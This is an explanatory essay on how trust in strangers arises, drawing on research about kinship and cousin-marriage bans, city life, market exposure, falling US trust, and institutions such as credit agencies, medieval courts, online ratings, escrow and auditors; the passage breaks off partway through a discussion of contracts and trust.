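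Cousin marriage may also have been rarer in the ancient world than the theory implies. Children of first cousins inherit long stretches of identical DNA from both parents. Ringbauer, Novembre and Steinrücken (2021), in *Parental relatedness through time revealed by runs of homozygosity in ancient DNA*, found enough of these stretches to suggest closely related parents in 3.0 percent of 1,785 ancient people, compared with 9.1 percent of a present-day sample. In the Levant, they found them in 2 of 28 ancient people and 30 of 102 living ones. So part of today's contrast between Europe and the Middle East may come from cousin marriage becoming more common in the Middle East, rather than disappearing from Europe. But the ancient sample is spread over 45,000 years and much of the world, and the test misses most marriages between second cousins.

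Some US states banned first-cousin marriage in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. *Economic Consequences of Kinship* (Ghosh, Hwang and Squires, 2023) estimated rates of cousin marriage from how often brides and grooms shared a surname, then followed families through census records. After a ban, families spread out, more people moved from the countryside to cities, and more changed occupation. This is more convincing causal evidence that looser kin ties change people's lives than the evidence from centuries of Church exposure, because the researchers could compare families before and after each ban. However, the census did not record whom people trusted.

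Looser kinship may also have helped create cities that governed themselves. Schulz argues in *Kin Networks and Institutional Development* that longer exposure to the Church fostered the growth of communes, which were medieval cities with participatory government. He also argues that communes formed more often in places and periods with stricter bans on cousin marriage. Citizens of a commune had to cooperate with people outside their families. Many later writers nonetheless expected city life to make people colder toward strangers.

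### City life

In 1887, the German sociologist Ferdinand Tönnies contrasted *Gemeinschaft* (community), held together by kinship, neighborhood and custom, with *Gesellschaft* (society), held together by contract and self-interest. He associated *Gesellschaft* with the big city. Georg Simmel argued in 1903 that city people meet too many others to respond warmly to each one without exhausting themselves. He thought they protect themselves with reserve, which looks like coldness to a visitor from a small town.

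The American psychologist Stanley Milgram made this idea testable. In *The Experience of Living in Cities* (1970), he argued that city dwellers are overloaded because they pass thousands of people a day, so they learn to ignore most of them, keep encounters short, and leave strangers' problems to others. He also reported an experiment in which his students rang doorbells, said they had lost the address of a friend who lived nearby, and asked to use the telephone. Each student was at least twice as likely to get inside a home in a small town as in Manhattan.

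People in Manhattan may have been right to keep the door shut, since crime was higher there, and their refusals could reflect danger rather than overload. Because letting in the wrong person can be disastrous, researchers tried less risky kinds of help, such as posting a lost letter or giving directions. Nancy Steblay pooled this work in a 1987 meta-analysis and concluded that people outside cities help strangers more. But in one meta-analysis of 46 studies, city people helped more in 9, and there was no difference in 10.

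*Neighbourhood wealth, not urbanicity, predicts prosociality towards strangers* (Zwirner and Raihani, 2020) argues that researchers in these studies tended to work in city centers and to use one figure for a whole city's wealth, ignoring differences between neighborhoods. If people in poor neighborhoods help less and researchers happen to test more of them in cities, city life can look like the cause.

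Zwirner and Raihani found that people in Britain helped strangers more often in wealthier neighborhoods, but found no clear difference by population density or between cities and smaller places. They worked in 12 cities and 12 towns and villages, choosing one wealthier and one poorer neighborhood in each city. They left 879 stamped letters on pavements and windscreens, dropped a handful of cards in front of 398 pedestrians, and stepped out to cross the road in front of 90 cars. People helped in 47 percent of the 1,367 trials. The odds of getting help were about 2.3 times as high in wealthier neighborhoods, roughly 58 percent versus 37 percent. When the experimenter asked for help directly, in person or in a note, 55 percent of city people and 49 percent of town people helped, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

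Other results from the same experiments also count against the idea that anonymity makes people unhelpful. Pedestrians walking alone picked up the cards 43 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for those with company, even though they had no companion to impress. When asked for help, 47 percent of pedestrians gave it, compared with 21 percent when no one asked. City people who walk past a stranger in trouble may often be willing to help if asked.

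The study left out London, the British city most like Milgram's Manhattan, and almost two thirds of its trials used letters. It also can't show that wealth itself makes people helpful. A lost-letter study across urban suburbs, *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour*, found that return rates followed residents' education and occupations, but did not consistently follow their economic resources or the crime rate.

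Posting a lost letter, like returning a lost wallet, doesn't require trusting anyone, and one group can help more than another while trusting less. In a study of 76 countries, *Greater income and financial well-being are associated with higher prosocial preferences*, people with higher incomes reported more help to strangers but less trust. So the British results don't show whether cities affect trust.

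Surveys of trust give little support to Tönnies or Simmel. Delhey and Newton's *Social trust* (2004), which compared 60 countries, found signs that rural societies tend to be less trusting and no evidence that large-scale urban society undermines trust. Urban countries are usually also richer and better governed, which could explain why they are no less trusting. But if city life seriously harmed trust in strangers, it would be surprising for the most rural countries to have so little of it.

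### Wider markets

City residents may never speak to most of the strangers they pass, but traders have to deal with strangers. One argument is that trade teaches fairness through self-interest. A shopkeeper who cheats a stranger loses a potential regular customer, so he treats strangers decently, and after enough years he may do it without thinking. His customers learn in turn that most strangers who sell things are honest. The opposing view is that markets train people to think about price and ignore the people a deal might hurt.

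The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who also worked on the Church study, and several colleagues compared 15 populations, from foragers in Tanzania to people in rural Missouri, in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010). They measured each population's reliance on markets by the share of its calories that people bought rather than hunted, gathered or grew. In one of their games, a player received about a day's wage and could give any part of it to an anonymous person from the same community.

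The Hadza of Tanzania, who bought almost none of their food, gave away about a quarter of the money on average, while people in Missouri, who bought all of theirs, gave nearly half. Across the 15 populations, people who relied more on markets made fairer offers. Followers of a world religion, such as Christianity or Islam, were also more generous in some of the games. Both results are correlations, and people who were already fair to outsiders may have found it easier to trade with them. The recipients were also anonymous members of the giver's own community.

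In *Market exposure and human morality* (2023), Enke studied the traditional stories of 943 preindustrial ethnic groups. Groups that used money and traded with other communities told more stories about trust, helping, guilt and moral rules that apply to everyone. To reduce the chance that this link arose because fair-minded groups traded more, he compared neighboring groups and looked at groups that traded more because they lived near old trade routes or varied landscapes. The pattern held, which makes some causal effect of markets more plausible. But the stories show what people admired, not necessarily how they behaved.

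Comparing people within the same village gives better evidence about behavior. Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco, in *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* (2023), studied 13 villages in Greenland, where some residents earn their living through the market and others mainly hunt and fish for their own households. They gave 543 people chances to gain money by breaking a rule. Market participants behaved more honestly toward anonymous people and treated strangers and fellow villagers alike, while the others were more honest toward fellow villagers than toward strangers. Because both groups lived in the same villages, differences in climate, history or local government can't explain the result. But occupations weren't randomly assigned, and people who are comfortable with outsiders may be more likely to take jobs that involve them.

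Devesh Rustagi's *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules* comes closer to an experiment. In a part of Ethiopia where rural markets were located almost by accident, he compared members of the same clan who lived at different distances from a market. Greater exposure to markets strengthened people's civic values and was associated with rules against cheating. The effect came from livestock markets. A seller knows far more about a sick cow than the buyer does, and the state did little to punish fraud, so people who wanted to trade animals had to find their own ways to keep one another honest.

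This suggests that what people trade matters. A customer who can inspect a sack of grain has little reason to think about the seller's character. A customer buying a cow has more reason to, because it may have faults she can't see. A community where many such sales go well has evidence that strangers can be honest, but it also has rules, and buyers may be relying on those rather than on the seller.

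The best-known evidence against markets comes from *Morals and Markets* (2013), an experiment in Bonn by the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech. They gave people a choice between receiving money and saving the life of a mouse. The mice were healthy surplus animals from research laboratories and would otherwise have been killed. When people decided alone, 46 percent let the mouse die for €10 or less. In a second group, a seller who had been given a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. In these pairs, 72 percent of sellers were willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, 76 percent were.

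Falk and Szech assigned people to these conditions at random, so something about the market conditions caused the difference. But the markets ran for ten rounds, while the people who decided alone chose only once. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir first reproduced the original pattern, using a different moral choice in place of the one about mice. They then had people who decided alone repeat their choice as many times as the traders did, and their behavior worsened too. Repetition, rather than trading, seems to have caused most of the apparent damage.

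Even without that problem, the mouse experiment would be weak evidence about trust between traders, because its victim was a third party who had no say in the deal. Falk and Szech measured concern for that third party, while the field studies measured honesty between buyers and sellers. A market could easily increase that honesty while making both sides less concerned about the animals, workers or neighbors their deal affects.

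Few experiments test whether markets raise trust itself. In one, *The Causal Effect of Market Priming on Trust*, participants randomly assigned to read phrases about markets and trade trusted strangers more in a trust game. But reading a few phrases is a poor substitute for years of trading, and effects of this kind have often failed to replicate. The evidence that markets make people expect more of strangers is therefore weaker than the evidence that markets make people fairer to them, which is reasonably good.

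### The rising cost of staying with people one knows

Yamagishi's emancipation theory, in which trust frees people to leave known partners for better offers, gives a reason to expect trust to rise as well. The better the offers from strangers, the more people lose by staying with partners they know, and the more useful trust becomes.

Suppose a trader earns 5 a round with a known partner. A stranger offers a deal that earns her 8 if he is honest and loses her 5 if he cheats. The stranger's deal is worth more on average only if at least 77 percent of strangers are honest. If an honest stranger's deal earns her 12, the threshold falls to 59 percent, and at 20 it falls to 40 percent.

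Suppose 70 percent of strangers are honest, but she believes only half are. When outside deals are worth 8, she loses nothing by her pessimism, because staying with her partner is the right choice. When they are worth 12, she still stays, and unknowingly gives up 1.9 a round. More trusting people around her do better, and their habits may spread. When outside deals are worth 20, she trades with strangers even though she thinks half of them are dishonest. Trade with strangers has then risen with no change in trust. Her opinion of them will improve only if she notices that they are more honest than she thought.

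An experiment by Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe (1998), *Uncertainty, Trust, and Commitment Formation in the United States and Japan*, supports part of the theory. In both countries, people stuck more closely to one partner when others could cheat them more easily, and less trusting people did so more than trusting ones. So distrust seems to keep people with partners they know. The experiment does not show that better outside offers make people more trusting.

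*Trust, cooperation, and market formation in the U.S. and Japan* (Macy and Sato, 2002) describes a computer simulation in which traders could deal with neighbors or go to a wider market and deal with strangers, adjusting their behavior according to what had worked. When traders rarely moved, they learned to cooperate with neighbors but had little chance to learn to trust anyone else. With more movement, trust and honesty toward strangers could grow together, because each made the other worthwhile. But when traders moved too often, cooperation broke down because nobody stayed long enough to learn it among neighbors.

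Macy and Sato proposed that Americans trust strangers more than the Japanese do because Americans move around more. Their simulation can only show that such a process is possible, but it suggests that more contact with strangers helps build trust up to a point, and that people first learn to cooperate in their neighborhoods.

Lin and Gelfand question whether this comparison is fair in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?* They argue that the usual survey question and the trust game both measure a distinctly Western kind of trust, in people about whom one knows nothing. Societies where people build trust through relationships then look distrustful, when they may only build it differently. This is a good reason not to call Japan a low-trust society, but it is a weaker objection to Yamagishi's theory, which is specifically about trust in complete strangers.

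### Falling trust in the United States

The United States is a society of cities, weak clans and wide markets, yet Americans have become less trusting. In the General Social Survey, 46 percent of Americans said in 1972 that most people can be trusted, and 34 percent said so in 2018, according to the Pew Research Center. Pew's own large survey in 2023–24 also found 34 percent. The General Social Survey moved partly online in 2021, so its figures since then are hard to compare with earlier ones.

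Trust in strangers varies widely among wealthy market societies. In the most recent wave of the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, conducted from 2017 to 2022, more than 70 percent of people in Denmark and Norway said that most people can be trusted, compared with about 37 percent in the United States. The figure was under 5 percent in Colombia and Zimbabwe.

Trust rose in some countries as their economies grew. In West Germany it rose from 9 percent in 1948 to 45 percent in 1993, according to figures cited by Delhey and Newton. In Denmark it rose from 47 percent in 1979 to 79 percent in 2009. *Danish Exceptionalism* (Sønderskov and Dinesen, 2014) attributes the rise mostly to better education and growing trust in the state. Danes and Germans were also using markets more over those years, so market growth alone can't explain why American trust fell.

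The survey may have begun too late to capture the change. About 40 percent of Americans lived in urban areas in 1900, compared with about 74 percent in 1970 and about 80 percent now. If moving to a city or buying from strangers changes how much people trust, most of that change in the United States happened before anyone asked the question. This would explain why trust stopped rising, but not why it fell.

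Changes in the makeup of the population explain part of the fall. In Pew's survey, 40 percent of white Americans said that most people can be trusted, compared with 21 percent of Black Americans and 23 percent of Hispanic Americans. The white share of adults has dropped from about 85 percent in the early 1970s to a little over 60 percent. If each group had always answered as it does today, that shift would have lowered the national figure by about 4 points, a third of the 12-point fall. The rest must come from people answering differently than similar people once did.

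In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam argued that a trusting generation that had joined clubs and civic groups was dying out, and that its children and grandchildren spent more time alone in front of the television. By contrast, Twenge, Campbell and Carter, in *Declines in Trust in Others and Confidence in Institutions* (2014), found that trust had fallen in all generations at about the same time, and that it was lowest when income inequality was highest. Inequality is a plausible cause, since people may doubt the honesty of those who are doing much better or worse than they are. But many other things changed in the United States over the forty years they studied, so the match between the two trends is weak evidence that inequality caused the decline in trust.

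Emancipation theory suggests another explanation. About 20 percent of Americans moved house each year in the mid-twentieth century, and fewer than 10 percent do now. If people learn to trust strangers by leaving familiar surroundings, as in Macy and Sato's simulation, then Americans who stay put have fewer chances to learn. Like the inequality explanation, this one rests on matching two long trends, so it deserves no more confidence.

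The strongest evidence comes from repeated interviews with the same people. Mewes, Fairbrother and colleagues, in *Experiences matter* (2021), used General Social Survey data on Americans interviewed up to three times between 2006 and 2014. People became less trusting after losing a job, and when they lost confidence in political institutions or became less satisfied with their income. Changes in their social ties made no clear difference, which counts against Putnam's explanation. The researchers also estimated how trust would have changed since the early 1970s if unemployment, confidence in institutions and satisfaction with income had stayed the same. They concluded that falling confidence and the lasting effects of unemployment could account for about half of the decline in trust.

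## Institutions that stand in for personal acquaintance

If losing confidence in institutions makes people warier of strangers, one reason may be that institutions help people deal with strangers in much the way that acquaintance helps them deal with relatives. Someone who buys from a stranger can get help from institutional substitutes for personal acquaintance, such as courts, brands, ratings and notaries. Some provide information about the stranger, some punish him for cheating, and some cover the buyer's loss.

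The sociologist Lynne Zucker argued in *Production of Trust* (1986) that Americans came to depend on such institutions between 1840 and 1920. Before that, they mostly trusted people they had dealt with or who shared their background. Shapiro's *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987) summarizes what Zucker thought had changed: immigrants and internal migrants brought different customs into the same towns, trade crossed longer distances and group boundaries, and firms grew, failed and changed hands too quickly for customers to get to know them.

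In Zucker's account, large firms with standard procedures, professional credentials, financial intermediaries and government regulation came to stand in for personal acquaintance. An investor in 1840 might have lent only to a merchant his father knew. By 1920 an investor could buy shares in a company he had never visited, after reading accounts signed by a certified public accountant, a title that New York State created in 1896.

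Loss of acquaintance was probably not the only reason these substitutes spread. Shapiro points out that professions use entry requirements to limit competition, so a license can spread because it benefits those who hold it. Some substitutes were older than Zucker's period. *Lawyers as Trusted Agents in Nineteenth-Century American Commerce* (2019) argues that fiduciary law, which obliges an agent to put a client's interests above his own, was already helping commerce grow early in the century.

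### Finding out about a stranger

American storekeepers in the 1840s often bought stock on credit from New York wholesalers who saw them once or twice a year. In 1841 Lewis Tappan, a silk merchant whose family firm had suspended payments in the panic of 1837, opened the Mercantile Agency to sell information about these storekeepers.

Suppose a storekeeper from Ohio asks a wholesaler for $500 of cloth on six months' credit. The wholesaler subscribes to a credit-reporting agency, so he goes to its office, where a clerk reads him the storekeeper's entry from a ledger. A lawyer in the storekeeper's town wrote the entry in return for debt-collection work that the agency sends him. It covers the storekeeper's property, debts and habits, including whether he drinks. The wholesaler then decides whether to ship the cloth. If the storekeeper never pays, the wholesaler loses $500 and the agency loses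 at most a subscriber. But the lawyer will report the default, and the next wholesaler who asks will hear about it, so the storekeeper has a reason to pay even though the agency has no power over him.

In the earlier example, a trader tempted to cheat stayed honest only if news of his cheating would reach a large enough share, q, of his future partners. The ledger raised q among wholesalers who never spoke to one another. It also spread whatever the lawyer believed, mixing facts with hearsay and prejudice, particularly against Jewish merchants, and the storekeeper had no chance to correct the entries.

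Churches could supply similar information. Shapiro cites Max Weber's account of American Protestant sects, which investigated a candidate's morals, put him on probation and voted on whether to admit him. Weber argued that a certificate of membership got a man credit everywhere, even from strangers who did not belong to the sect.

### Punishing a cheat

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, asked how merchants could punish a cheat who had left town. In their model, traders never meet the same partner twice and know nothing about a new partner's past, so without an institution everyone cheats. They then add a judge who keeps records but has no police.

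In the earlier example, an honest trade pays each side 5, a cheat gets 12, and a payment next round is worth 95 percent of one today. Suppose that under this system it also costs 1 to question the judge and 3 to bring a complaint.

Before trading, each merchant asks the judge whether the other has an unpaid judgment. If either merchant has one, or did not ask, the honest course is to refuse the trade. Otherwise they trade. If one cheats, the other complains to the judge, who awards damages. The cheat can ignore the award, but then the judge records it as unpaid, and nobody will trade with him again.

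An honest merchant earns 4 a round after paying the judge's fee, and earning 4 every round from the next one on is worth 76 today. A cheat will therefore pay any judgment up to 76 to stay in the market. The award has to be at least 3 for the victim to bother complaining, and at least 7 to make cheating unprofitable. Any award between 7 and 76 keeps everyone honest. The range narrows if paying is costly, for example because a merchant has to sell land or ships at a loss. If every 10 a cheat pays costs him 20, he will refuse any award above 38.

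The judge hears complaints only from merchants who paid to ask about their trading partner, so a merchant who skips the fee has no protection. Since nobody cheats, nobody complains, and the system costs only the fee of 1 per merchant per round. Milgrom and colleagues think state courts eventually replaced this system because a court that can seize property makes the fee unnecessary, which saves more as trade grows. This fits Dixit's argument that courts become worthwhile only in a large enough world.

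They based the model partly on the "law merchant", the commercial rules that medieval merchants are supposed to have developed and enforced themselves, and partly on the fairs of Champagne, the center of European trade in the thirteenth century. Historians have challenged both. In *The Medieval Law Merchant*, Kadens calls the law merchant story a myth and argues that medieval trade had little need for a special law.

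Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, show that the fairs relied on public courts rather than private judges. The counts of Champagne appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could fine debtors, jail them and confiscate their goods. Merchants could also choose among the counts' ordinary courts, town courts and church courts. One priory's court was known for quick judgments and low fees. Edwards and Ogilvie think this competition encouraged fair decisions.

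Their evidence refutes the claim that the fairs worked without a state, but it is weaker against the model's main idea. Milgrom and colleagues had already said that a local lord could appoint the judges. The wardens also banned debtors from the fairs, which is roughly the punishment in the model. A ban could hurt even merchants who lived beyond the counts' reach.

Greif (2006), in *The Birth of Impersonal Exchange*, describes what he calls the community responsibility system, another way to reach a cheat who had gone home. Suppose a merchant from Florence buys cloth on credit from a merchant from Ypres, in Flanders, and leaves without paying. The Ypres merchant asks the court in Florence to make the Florentine pay. If it refuses, the court in Ypres jails any Florentines in town and seizes their goods to cover the debt.

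These Florentines had nothing to do with the cloth, but they can put pressure on the debtor and on the judges at home. The judges in Florence might want to protect a local man, but doing so would hurt all the Florentine merchants who trade with Ypres. Florence can avoid this only by giving up that trade. The seller therefore needs to know which town the buyer belongs to, but doesn't need to know anything about his character.

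According to *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange*, the community responsibility system had a cost advantage. A reputation network costs money for every new trading relationship, and a central legal system is expensive to set up, while community responsibility used courts that the towns already had. But it punished innocent people, and it worked only if traders could tell who belonged to which town. Greif dates a shift toward individual responsibility to the late thirteenth century. He argues that the system undermined itself, since trade made towns larger and more varied, and membership easier to fake.

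Edwards and Ogilvie deny that the Champagne fairs depended on this system either, but some of their own cases involve collective threats. When men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban every Piacenzan merchant unless the victims received compensation. He was a prince protecting his revenue rather than a town court retaliating for a citizen, but he too threatened a whole community over what some of its members had done.

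### Who bears the loss

The sociologist James Coleman, in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), described three kinds of intermediary in trust, the adviser, the guarantor and the entrepreneur, who differ in what they stand to lose.

Tappan's agency acted as an adviser. Suppose a baker wants to borrow $1,000 from a woman who has never met him, and an adviser tells her that the baker is reliable. If the baker defaults, she loses $1,000, and the adviser loses only some of her confidence in his judgment.

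A guarantor promises to pay the lender if the baker does not, so she loses money only if both fail to pay. She can lend even if she thinks the baker is a poor risk, as long as she trusts the guarantor.

An entrepreneur, in Coleman's sense, gathers money from many people and decides where to place it. For example, a bank might take $1,000 from each of 100 savers, add $10,000 of its own, and make 110 loans of $1,000. Ignoring interest, if ten borrowers default and repay nothing, the bank's own money covers the loss. From the eleventh default on, the savers' money is at risk. In an investment fund, savers share losses from the first default. In either case, the savers never hear of the borrowers and trust whoever chose them.

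A guarantor has a stronger reason than an adviser to find out whether the baker is honest. But a guarantee also changes how the other parties behave. Shapiro reports that some argue insurance against dishonesty or error makes people careless because somebody else will pay. Others reply that insurers make their customers more careful by inspecting premises, auditing books and charging more to firms with bad records.

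People don't always accept a guarantee that is offered to them. In 1823, the Massachusetts Hospital Life Insurance Company collected $696 in life insurance premiums, while its business of managing money in trust brought in almost $70,000. Shapiro takes these figures from the sociologist Viviana Zelizer, who argued that the public saw life insurance as a hazardous business.

### Online ratings

An online marketplace can do all three jobs in a single sale. When someone buys a used book from an independent seller on Amazon, she reads what earlier buyers said about the seller and pays Amazon, which keeps a percentage. The seller ships the book directly to her, and she can then add her own comment. Buyers use these comments to judge sellers and to punish those who send torn books or none at all.

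In *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) tested how well such feedback replaces dealing with the same person repeatedly. They had 144 students trade for 30 rounds, usually alternating between buying and selling. The buyer and seller each began a round with 35 cents. The buyer could keep her money or pay 35 cents for an item worth 50 to her. A seller who shipped the item spent 20 cents and ended with 50, while one who kept the money without shipping ended with 70.

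In one market, players met a new partner each round and knew nothing about him, and buyers bought 37 percent of the time. In a second, buyers could see whether each new seller had shipped in the past, and they bought 56 percent of the time. In a third, the same two players stayed together throughout, and buyers bought 83 percent of the time. In theory, seeing a seller's record should have worked as well as staying with the same seller, because buyers had accurate information about the seller in both markets.

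Bolton and colleagues give two reasons why it did not. One is that trying out an unknown seller mostly benefits other people. In the feedback market, a buyer who bought from a seller with no record ended up with 31 cents on average, less than the 35 cents she would have had by not buying, and it was later buyers who could use what she learned. When partners stayed together, she could use the information herself, and buying from an untested seller left her with 40 cents on average.

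The other reason is that buyers who had been cheated by one seller bought less often from honest ones. When a seller's last order had gone well, buyers bought about 58 percent of the time if another seller had just cheated them, and about 67 percent of the time if their last purchase had arrived. An honest sale therefore helps every seller the buyer meets later, and the seller who made it gets only part of the benefit.

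In both markets with records, trade collapsed in the last two rounds, when a good record was about to become useless. Much of the buyers' confidence was evidently what Yamagishi calls assurance, the expectation that sellers would ship because it was in their interest. Some sellers still shipped when they had nothing to gain from it.

The experiment made feedback look more accurate than it is in real markets, because the computer recorded every outcome truthfully. Real buyers write the ratings themselves, and many give higher ratings than they think the seller deserves. Keser and Späth (2020) review the evidence for this rating inflation in *The Value of Bad Ratings*. Among Airbnb guests who said privately that they would not recommend a host, 20 percent still gave a favorable public rating. On eBay, buyers complained to the company much more often than they left negative ratings. Some buyers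 kept quiet because they feared the seller would retaliate. On the Chinese marketplace Taobao, the system counted a missing rating as positive.

Keser and Späth tested what happens when people can't give bad ratings. In their version of the trust game, 300 people in Göttingen played 20 rounds with changing partners, and senders could choose whether to rate receivers after each round. Some groups could give positive or negative ratings, others only positive ones, and the rest only negative ones.

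Senders risked an average of 7.04 of their 10 units when both positive and negative ratings were available, and 6.07, or 14 percent less, when only positive ones were. With only negative ratings they risked 7.11, about as much as with both. When both kinds were available, receivers returned 51 percent of what they got, compared with 46 percent with only positive ratings and 52 percent with only negative ones, though the difference between 51 and 46 percent could be due to chance. With only positive ratings, an unrated round could mean a bad experience, an average one or no deal at all.

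*The Emergence of Trust Networks under Uncertainty* (Cheshire and Cook, 2004) describes an experiment by Yamagishi and Matsuda in which traders who could build up only negative reputations sold better goods at first, but learned to shed a bad record by coming back under a new name. Positive reputations worked better in the long run because a trader who changed names lost the good reputation he had built.

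The two results are compatible, because players in Göttingen could not change their identities. When people can easily open new accounts, a bad record deters hardly anyone, so buyers have to rely on good records that take time to earn. A system without bad ratings loses its most useful information if new accounts are hard or impossible to get.

A good record does not rule out planned fraud either, since ratings, like gossip, fail to deter cheating when the temptation is large enough. Cheshire and Cook cite the sociologist Peter Kollock's description of sellers who work hard to earn good ratings, take many large orders at once, and disappear with the money.

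### Ratings and prejudice

Strangers also judge one another by name, face and background, and ratings might give them a better basis for judgment. *Reputation offsets trust judgments based on social biases among Airbnb users* (Abrahao et al., 2017) describes an investment game in which 8,906 Airbnb users saw short profiles of people they could trust with credits. Players tended to trust people who resembled them, such as in age or marital status. Good ratings and many reviews could outweigh this preference, and data on a million real Airbnb interactions showed a similar pattern.

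For *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2017) created Airbnb guest accounts that had no such record and differed only in name, then sent requests to about 6,400 listings in five American cities. Hosts accepted roughly 50 percent of requests from guests with distinctively white names and 42 percent from guests with distinctively Black names. The gap was largest among hosts who had never had a Black guest.

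These experiments suggest that ratings reduce prejudice mainly against people who already have them. A guest needs a first host to earn a first review, and prejudice makes that host harder to find. New sellers in the experiment by Bolton and colleagues faced the same problem without any prejudice, because buyers lost money on average by trying newcomers. Airbnb also created some of the opportunity to discriminate by showing hosts a guest's name before they decided whether to accept the booking, a step that doesn't exist at hotels that take bookings automatically.

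### Escrow and refunds

Escrow, which Taobao offered through its payment service, Alipay, protects a buyer even from a seller with no record. If escrow were added to the game that Bolton and colleagues used, a seller who did not ship would end with the 35 he started with instead of 70. Shipping would give him 50, so he would ship.

The buyer can now cheat. Suppose she receives the item, says it never came, and gets her 35 back. She ends with 85, counting the item's value of 50, and the seller ends with 15. If the platform always sides with buyers, honest sellers will leave or raise their prices, and if it always sides with sellers, escrow protects nobody. The platform therefore has to judge disputes using evidence such as delivery records and photographs, and it will make mistakes.

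A refund guarantee makes the platform a guarantor in Coleman's sense, at least until it recovers the money from the seller. Because the platform covers losses from fraud, it has a reason to remove fraudulent sellers. It also has a reason to reject doubtful claims, and losing one disappointed customer matters less to the platform than losing the money matters to the buyer. The buyer therefore has to trust the platform instead of the seller.

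### Trusting the guardians

Shapiro describes this as a general problem. People rely on agents such as doctors, banks and journalists because they lack the time, access or expertise to do the work themselves. For the same reasons, they can't check the agent's work, so they rely on what she calls guardians of trust: auditors, inspectors, licensing boards and insurers. But guardians are agents too, who know more than the people they serve, work out of sight and can take bribes, so setting another guardian over them raises the same problem.

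Milgrom and colleagues considered a version of this problem in which the judge threatens to report an honest merchant as a cheat unless he pays a bribe. In their solution, every merchant expects that paying once will bring the same demand in every later round. With the numbers used above, a merchant who refuses loses one round's trade but keeps later rounds worth 76 to him. If he pays, he can trade and cheat this round, which brings him at most 11 after the judge's fee, but later rounds are then worth nothing to him. He therefore refuses and stays away that round, so the judge loses a fee and gets no bribe.

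A merchant who really has cheated is a harder case. He would pay the judge to hide his unpaid judgment, and both would profit at the next victim's expense. Milgrom and colleagues thought this kind of corruption was probably the hardest to deter, and they did not solve it in their model.

Shapiro worried most about guardians who are paid by the people they check. Companies pay the accountants who audit them, and firms that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them. An accounting firm that gets half its revenue from one client may go out of business if it reports truthfully on that client, and may also lose consulting work for the same client. Swindlers can also invent a guardian. Some sellers of worthless shares made up an insurance company that supposedly protected investors' money, and gave it a logo like that of the federal agency that insures bank deposits.

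The French crown took over Champagne in 1285 and was supposed to protect the merchants at its fairs, but it soon used the fairs to raise money and to fight Flanders. In January 1297, royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods. The confiscations left some Flemish merchants unable to pay their debts, and the authorities then banned them from the fairs for not paying. According to Edwards and Ogilvie, revenue from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9. Later kings repeatedly issued ordinances to revive the fairs but kept restrictions on the wool trade, and Italian merchants went to Bruges and London instead. The merchants could punish the crown by leaving, as they can punish the judge in the model, but the crown evidently wanted immediate money and victory more than it wanted the fairs to last.

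Reformers had more success after the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that hid large debts. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, the kind of conflict of interest Shapiro had described in 1987. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also ended the profession's self-regulation and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

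This only partly fixed the problem, because companies still pay their auditors and people now had to trust the new board as well. In 2018, federal prosecutors charged former employees of the board with leaking its confidential inspection plans to KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, which wanted to know which of its audits the board would examine. The leak had come to light the year before, after someone inside KPMG reported it.

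## Whether such institutions build trust in strangers or replace it

A buyer protected by a court, a rating system or an escrow service can deal with a stranger without judging whether he is honest. After years of such deals she may think better of strangers, or she may know no more about their honesty than before. Researchers test this by letting people deal under some form of enforcement, removing it, and comparing them with people who never had it. Enforcement crowds in trust or honesty if people show more of it afterwards than the comparison group does, and crowds it out if they show less.

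The best-known case of crowding out is a field study. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centers in Israel where parents sometimes came late to collect their children. Six of the centers introduced a small fine. Late pickups at those centers about doubled and stayed at that level after the fine was dropped. Parents had apparently been coming on time partly out of consideration for the staff, and the fine made lateness seem like something they could pay for.

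### What people learn from an honest deal

Suppose a woman thinks half of all strangers are honest and the other half would cheat whenever they would gain by it. She buys something from a stranger, and it arrives as described. What she learns depends on whether a cheat would have done the same.

Suppose a buyer thinks a seller is equally likely to be honest or a cheat, and the seller then delivers. If nobody enforces the deal, perhaps nine cheats in ten would have kept her money, so the delivery is strong evidence and she should raise the chance that the seller is honest to 91 percent. If the seller has a rating to protect, perhaps only three cheats in ten would have kept it, and the chance is 59 percent. If a court makes cheating pointless, every cheat delivers too, and the chance stays at 50 percent. In that case, she could receive a thousand perfect deliveries without learning whether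 sellers are honest. Gambetta's Sicilians were in much the same position, because they credited the mafia whenever anyone kept a promise.

But the buyer only learns from deals she makes. Without enforcement, 45 percent of her purchases would go wrong at these odds, so she may never buy anything. She will probably learn most when enforcement makes strangers safe enough to try, but not so safe that she can't learn anything from an honest deal.

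*Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* (Kuwabara, 2015) makes this argument for online ratings and adds that people draw similar conclusions about themselves. Someone who trusts strangers only under a contract may conclude that she does so because of the contract and is not a trusting person. A seller who delivers to avoid a fine may come to think he is honest only when he has to be, while one who delivers and gets a favorable comment from the buyer has some reason to think of himself as honest.

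### Withdrawing a contract

Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan tested how binding contracts affect trust after the contracts are removed. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers*, one player in their experiment had $8 and could keep it or hand it to a partner, in which case it became $24. The partner could split the $24 evenly or take $20 and leave the first player $4. On average, the first player gains by handing the money over if more than half of partners split it evenly.

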